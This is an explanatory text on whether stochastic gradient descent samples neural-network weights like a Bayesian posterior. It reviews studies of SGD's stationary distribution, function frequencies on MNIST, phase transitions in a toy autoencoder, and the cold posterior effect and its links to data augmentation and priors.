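Nobody knows the process that produced the labels in a collection of photographs. Goldt and colleagues took some of their inputs from images of handwritten digits, but a teacher network still supplied the labels. With real labels, researchers can still calculate a posterior, but they have to guess the prior over weights and the noise model, and the proof that nothing beats the posterior mean requires both to be correct. In the one-weight example, the learner who assumed a noise variance of 4 instead of 1 did worse on average than plain least squares.

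A trained network may well therefore predict better than the posterior that a researcher has written down. Experiments can still test whether SGD finds networks with roughly the probabilities that this posterior gives them, and whether an average over the posterior predicts better than a network trained by SGD, though either could be true without the other.

### SGD as a sampler around one minimum

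SGD with a constant step size never quite settles, because each random batch gives a slightly different gradient. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, calculated how the weights spread out around a minimum of the loss and compared this spread with the posterior.

One weight is enough to see the idea. Let the loss be the average over n examples, with each example carrying an equal share of the penalty that represents the prior. Put the minimum at w = 0, let A be the curvature there, and let C be the variance of the gradient from a single example. With step size η and batches of B examples, one step of SGD is

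w ← (1 − ηA)w + noise of variance η²C/B.

The first term pulls the weight towards the minimum and the second pushes it away at random. For small η, the two balance when the variance of w is

ηC/(2AB).

Near the same minimum, the posterior is approximately a Gaussian with variance 1/(nA). The SGD iterates have the same variance if the step size is η = 2B/(nC), so SGD then draws approximate posterior samples without any added noise.

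With many weights, A and C become matrices, and the covariance Σ of the weights satisfies

AΣ + ΣA = (η/B)C.

If the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction, Σ and the posterior's covariance are both proportional to the inverse of A, so a single step size makes them equal in all directions. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) similarly shows that SGD would follow Langevin dynamics if its noise had the same strength everywhere and in every direction.

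This condition fails even when the model is correct and there are many examples. In that case C equals A, and the equation gives SGD the same spread in every direction, whereas the posterior is narrower where the loss is steeper. If two weights have curvatures 100 and 1, and the step size minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions (the measure Mandt and colleagues use), SGD's variance is about twice the posterior's in the steep direction and about a fiftieth of it in the flat one. Multiplying every gradient by the inverse of C would correct the mismatch, but for a network with a million weights, C is a million-by-million matrix.

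The calculation assumes that the gradient noise is Gaussian, that its covariance is constant over the region SGD visits, that the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous, and that the loss is quadratic with positive curvature in every direction. Mandt and colleagues expect these assumptions to hold approximately once SGD is close to a minimum, but say they often fail during the earlier search phase.

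SGD is also hard to treat as posterior sampling near the minimum of a deep network's loss. Many changes to the weights, such as the rotations in the network with a squared activation, leave the network's function unchanged, and without a weight penalty the loss has zero curvature in those directions. If the network fits every example exactly under the squared loss, each example's gradient is zero, so the noise disappears and SGD stops at a point instead of sampling around it. Engineers also usually reduce the step size during training, which leaves no stationary distribution to compare with the posterior.

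The posterior of a deep network does not look like a narrow Gaussian either. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled it for an image classifier in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* and found that most weights varied about as much under the posterior as under the prior. On a plane through three samples from one run, the posterior density appeared to have three separate peaks. So even where the Gaussian theory is accurate, it describes only the spread around one minimum, while the test error depends more on which minimum SGD reaches.

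### How often SGD finds each function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared functions rather than weights. They defined a function as the list of labels that a network gives to a fixed set of 100 test images. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, as odd or even.

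They trained this network a million times on the same 10,000 images, starting from new random weights each time and stopping at the first pass through the data with no training errors. The share of runs that ended in a given function estimates the probability that SGD finds that function.

The prior is the distribution of functions that random, untrained weights produce, and the posterior is that distribution restricted to functions that fit the training set. Sampling the posterior directly would be hopeless, because hardly any random network fits 10,000 labels. Mingard and colleagues instead used the infinite-width limit, in which a random network's outputs have a joint Gaussian distribution (a Gaussian process). With the squared loss, they could draw a million samples from the posterior without further approximation.

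There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label the test images. The same few tens of labellings made up 90 per cent of the probability under both SGD and posterior sampling, and each one's two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 labellings that both methods found accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the posterior samples. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for a posterior sample.

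The match is a little less remarkable than the number 10³⁰ suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a function is close to the product of separate probabilities for each image. At an error below 2 per cent, most images are easy and a typical network gets one or two of the 100 wrong. If SGD and the posterior give roughly the same error probabilities for a handful of difficult digits, they will automatically give similar probabilities for hundreds of functions.

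The agreement also held, though less closely, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), a recurrent network on film reviews and a small radar data set. Most of these tests used the cross-entropy loss, for which Mingard and colleagues had to estimate the posterior probabilities with a further approximation, expectation propagation. These estimates were still strongly correlated with the probabilities from SGD, but no longer close to equal to them. The two were closer when a convolutional network was trained on the clothing pictures with the squared loss, so part of the mismatch probably comes from the approximation rather than from SGD.

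Some differences between SGD and the posterior are real, however. With the ADAM optimiser and the cross-entropy loss, the average error on the digits was 1.13 per cent with batches of 32 images and 2.67 per cent with batches of 512. The posterior does not depend on the batch size, so it cannot predict this difference. Mingard and colleagues describe the posterior as the main influence on what training finds, and the optimiser's settings as a correction. Here, changing the batch size more than doubles the error, which matters to anyone predicting a trained network's performance.

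The largest disagreement came when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20 per cent of the training labels. The average test error was then 13.4 per cent for the trained networks and 5.8 per cent for posterior samples. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3 per cent of the posterior's probability, but only 24.3 per cent of the training runs. They explain that on clean digits, the most probable functions are so much more probable than the rest that almost any reasonable search would find them, while with random labels the differences are smaller and the details of training matter more.

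An infinitely wide network also has an exact theory of gradient descent with very small steps, called the neural tangent kernel. On the digits, the functions it produced covered only 65.8 per cent of the SGD runs, even though one would expect a theory of training to describe SGD better than a posterior does. Its average error of 1.69 per cent was close to SGD's, so comparing average errors alone would have hidden the difference in functions.

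The experiments compare SGD with single posterior samples, so they do not test whether a trained network predicts as well as the posterior average. They are also limited to small test sets, because each function becomes too rare to count on larger ones. The evidence best supports the view that SGD resembles a posterior sampler when the task is easy and the training labels are clean. This resemblance does not hold for every model in which many solutions fit the data, and the linear classifiers in *How abundant are good interpolators?* are a counterexample.

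### Jumps in the posterior and jumps in training

A posterior changes as the training set grows, and a network changes as training proceeds. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared the two kinds of change in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The inputs have six components, of which only one at a time is nonzero, and the network squeezes them into two hidden numbers:

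output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Because Chen and colleagues chose the input distribution, they could write the expected loss as a formula. No setting of the weights reconstructs every input perfectly, so there is no teacher to recover.

Each input component has a column of W, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. In several configurations where the gradient of the loss is zero, the arrows form a regular polygon. In the pentagon, five components have arrows of equal length and the network does not represent the sixth, while in the hexagon all six have arrows.

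For n examples, the total posterior probability of the region around such a configuration is roughly

exp(−nL − λ log n − constant),

where L is the expected loss and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how precisely the weights have to be set. For the pentagon and the hexagon, λ is half the number of independent quantities that the configuration fixes. Moving from pentagon to hexagon fixes one more arrow (two numbers) and one more bias, so λ rises by 3/2, from 7 to 8.5, while the loss falls from 0.069 to 0.048. The hexagon's advantage in loss grows in proportion to n and its disadvantage in complexity only as log n. The posterior therefore prefers the pentagon when data are scarce and jumps to the hexagon when there are enough. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior and confirmed the main jump that the formula predicts.

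SGD passed through the same polygons. Its loss plateaued between sudden drops, and at each drop the arrows changed configuration and the estimated learning coefficient rose. In both cases, simple configurations with a high loss gave way to more complex ones with a lower loss. Chen and colleagues propose that every such jump in training has an underlying jump in the posterior, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis.

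Only the order of the configurations corresponds. The posterior jumps as examples are added, whereas SGD jumps as it takes more steps, and the formula contains no training time to connect the two. Some configurations may also matter only for SGD. One variant of the pentagon gives the ignored component a positive bias. It has the same learning coefficient as the hexagon and a higher loss (0.062), so, constants aside, it has less posterior weight than the hexagon at every sample size. But the gradient is zero there, so SGD could slow down near it. A shared sequence of configurations is also weak evidence that SGD samples from a posterior, because plateaus occur in gradient training for other reasons. Saad and Solla's equations explain them in narrow networks without any posterior.

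### Sharpened posteriors that predict better

If the prior and noise model are correct, changing the posterior can only make predictions worse on average. One such change is lowering the temperature T below 1, which sharpens the posterior by raising it to the power 1/T. With a Gaussian prior, T = 1/10 has the same effect as copying every training example ten times and dividing the prior variance by ten.

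In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel, Roth and colleagues found that such "cold" posteriors did better than the true one. They used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They averaged the predictions of 27 networks, sampled with a version of Langevin dynamics that computes gradients on batches. At T = 1, this average classified 88.2 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 92.2 per cent for a single network trained by SGD. The average improved markedly below T = 1/10, and at T = 1/10,000 it was better than the SGD network. A text classifier for film reviews showed the same pattern, with 82 per cent accuracy at T = 1 and the best results between T = 0.01 and 0.2.

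Wenzel and colleagues first checked whether their sampler caused the effect. In a small teacher-student experiment, they drew a network with ten neurons per hidden layer from the prior, used it to label 100 random inputs, and sampled the posterior of similar networks given these labels. The best temperature was T = 1, as the theory requires. HMC, a more accurate sampler, gave nearly the same results. On real data, changing the batch size did not remove the effect, and an extrapolation to infinitely many networks indicated that a larger sample of networks would not have removed it either.

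That left the prior and the noise model. The prior gave every weight a normal distribution with variance 1. When Wenzel and colleagues drew random networks from it, each one assigned nearly all the photographs to only a few classes. A prior that favors such networks poorly describes what anyone believes about photographs. However, no other variance they tried removed the effect, and in simpler networks the effect grew stronger with more layers or more neurons per layer.

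This result seems to conflict with that of Mingard and colleagues, who found that a posterior sample was slightly better than an SGD network. Mingard and colleagues considered only functions that fit every training label, whereas the posterior of Wenzel and colleagues treats the labels as noisy, so at T = 1 it includes many networks that make training errors. Lowering the temperature removes most of these networks and brings the posterior closer to the kind that Mingard and colleagues studied. The tasks and approximations also differ, so this difference is probably not the whole explanation.

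### A more accurate sample of the posterior

Izmailov and colleagues measured how well the posterior predicts with almost no approximation. They ran HMC on 512 specialised processors, computing gradients over the full training set. Their image classifier was a ResNet-20 without batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch and so does not fit a standard noise model. They trained it on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. Each posterior sample took about 70,000 gradient steps, and the whole run was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for a single SGD network.

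The table gives results for the same network and training images. The ensemble averages 50 SGD networks from different random starts. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) samples by adding noise to SGD and needs less compute than HMC. Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight. "Agreement" is the share of ordinary test images on which a method predicts the same class as HMC. For HMC, agreement is measured between one run and the other two.

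| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| Ensemble of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |

On ordinary images, the posterior average at T = 1 is 6 percentage points more accurate than a single SGD network. Most of this advantage comes from averaging, because an ensemble of SGD networks closes about four fifths of the gap. Similarly, for gradient descent with a squared activation, averaging over starts was enough to reach the optimum. Here the ensemble is still slightly less accurate than HMC. It disagrees with HMC on 8.5 per cent of the images, while HMC runs disagree with each other on 6 per cent. SGD from random starts therefore does not sample exactly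 this posterior, but it approximates the posterior's predictions better than mean-field variational inference, a method designed to approximate posteriors.

HMC also had the highest accuracy on a harder image set with 100 classes and on film reviews. On five small regression problems, using a single hidden layer of 50 neurons, it usually did better than the alternatives. On the Boston house prices, one of the five, two approximations that need less computation had a slightly lower average error, which could happen only by chance if the prior were correct.

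We can never be certain that such a sampler has found all the important regions of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compared separate runs and found that 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, and 98 per cent on the film reviews, passed a standard test of convergence. Some individual weights failed it badly. The predictions are the better guide to convergence because different weights can give the same function, but neither test can detect regions that no run visited.

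### The part that data augmentation plays

Wenzel and colleagues had trained on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the images, a standard practice called data augmentation, but Izmailov and colleagues had not. When Izmailov and colleagues reran the earlier image classifier code without augmentation, the cold posterior effect disappeared, and they concluded that augmentation was its main cause. Little of the effect had remained when Wenzel and colleagues removed both augmentation and batch normalisation. Accuracy in that run was 87.1 per cent at T = 1 and 87.8 per cent at the best lower temperature.

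A plausible reason is that the usual posterior formula counts each photograph once, even when the network trains on several altered copies of it. The copies contain more information than the photograph alone, because the network can learn from them that flipping or shifting an image does not change its class. Lowering the temperature gives each photograph more weight, which partly corrects the undercounting. Izmailov and colleagues did not run HMC with augmentation, so this explanation was not tested with their best sampler.

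Augmentation also cannot explain the result for film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues did not use it there. Izmailov and colleagues used HMC on the same type of text network and tried six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, of which T = 1 gave the best accuracy. The two experiments used different samplers and different priors, with a weight variance of 1 in the earlier experiment and between 1/50 and 1/40 in the later one. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

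The lack of augmentation also affects the comparison with SGD. The single SGD network in the table reached 83.4 per cent accuracy, while the one Wenzel and colleagues trained with augmentation reached 92.2 per cent. The networks and the number of images differed slightly, but augmentation probably accounts for most of the difference. HMC's 89.6 per cent is well above SGD when neither uses augmentation, but below SGD as engineers normally use it. Neither experiment shows a posterior at T = 1 that beats the usual training recipe on CIFAR-10.

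### Corrupted test images

The last column of the table shows how the same networks did on photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, such as added noise. On these, HMC does no better than a single SGD network and is 6 percentage points behind the ensemble. When the corruption was strong, the average of 720 HMC samples was usually worse than one SGD network. On handwritten digits with strong noise, a small SGD network was right about 60 per cent of the time, and a single HMC sample only about 20 per cent.

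This result is more informative about the prior than the one on ordinary images. The proof in the first section holds for each test input separately, whether or not it resembles the training data, as long as the same teacher supplies the label. With a correct prior, HMC should therefore also have been the best method on corrupted images. Unless the true labelling rule is a very unusual draw from the prior, the model must be wrong in a way that is hard to detect from ordinary test images.

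It makes sense that the error shows up on unfamiliar inputs, because the prior determines the prediction where the training data provide little information, and Izmailov and colleagues had found that most weights keep nearly their full prior spread. The effects of these weights may largely cancel or not matter on ordinary images, but noise in the input can expose them. Lower temperatures made the predictions more robust, so a cold posterior can help here even without data augmentation. Among the samplers that need less compute than HMC, those that matched its predictions more closely also tended to be less robust, which suggests that the weakness comes from the posterior rather than from a fault in the HMC runs.

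### Cold posteriors in 2026

Practical Bayesian methods use approximations because HMC takes too much computation, so the cold posterior effect that their users see may come from the approximation. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) tested seven approximate methods on handwritten digits, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, without data augmentation. Each method was combined with four families of priors, some of which allow much larger weights than a Gaussian does, and with temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth.

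The strength of the cold posterior effect depended on the method but hardly at all on the prior family. The effect was strong for two versions of mean-field variational inference. Results were mixed for the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one trained network. The effect was weak for "particle" methods, which train several networks together and push them apart, and somewhat clearer when these methods pushed apart the networks' outputs instead of their weights.

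The effect appeared without augmentation, so augmentation cannot be its only cause. Cheng and colleagues point to a 2026 analysis by Odgers and others, which found that mean-field variational inference can overestimate how much the predictions vary. Lowering the temperature partly corrects this. Better results at a low temperature may therefore come from correcting the approximation's error, and are not enough to conclude that the exact posterior predicts badly.

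The exact posterior may still have problems. Cheng and colleagues list three explanations that remain under discussion: the noise model, the prior and the approximation. The noise model is suspect because the standard image sets have been filtered and cleaned, so their labels may be more reliable than the model assumes. In the one-weight example, the learner who assumed a noise variance of 4 could correct for overestimating the noise by counting every label four times. Augmentation is also part of the noise-model explanation, but work from 2022 found that the cold effect can persist even when the model treats augmentation in a principled way.

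The evidence on priors is also divided. Fortuin and colleagues found earlier, using a stochastic-gradient sampler, that priors with heavier tails improved predictions and weakened the cold effect. With HMC, Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracies of 86.3 to 86.9 per cent on film reviews for three different priors, and they argued that the architecture shapes the prior over functions much more than the weight distribution does. Cheng and colleagues' experiments fit that view, but they kept the width of each prior fixed and did not test priors designed for a particular architecture.

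In these experiments, the particle methods often matched or exceeded the accuracy of a network trained by SGD, while the mean-field methods were the least accurate even at their best temperature. The particle methods usually did about as well at low temperatures as at T = 1, and in several cases slightly better.
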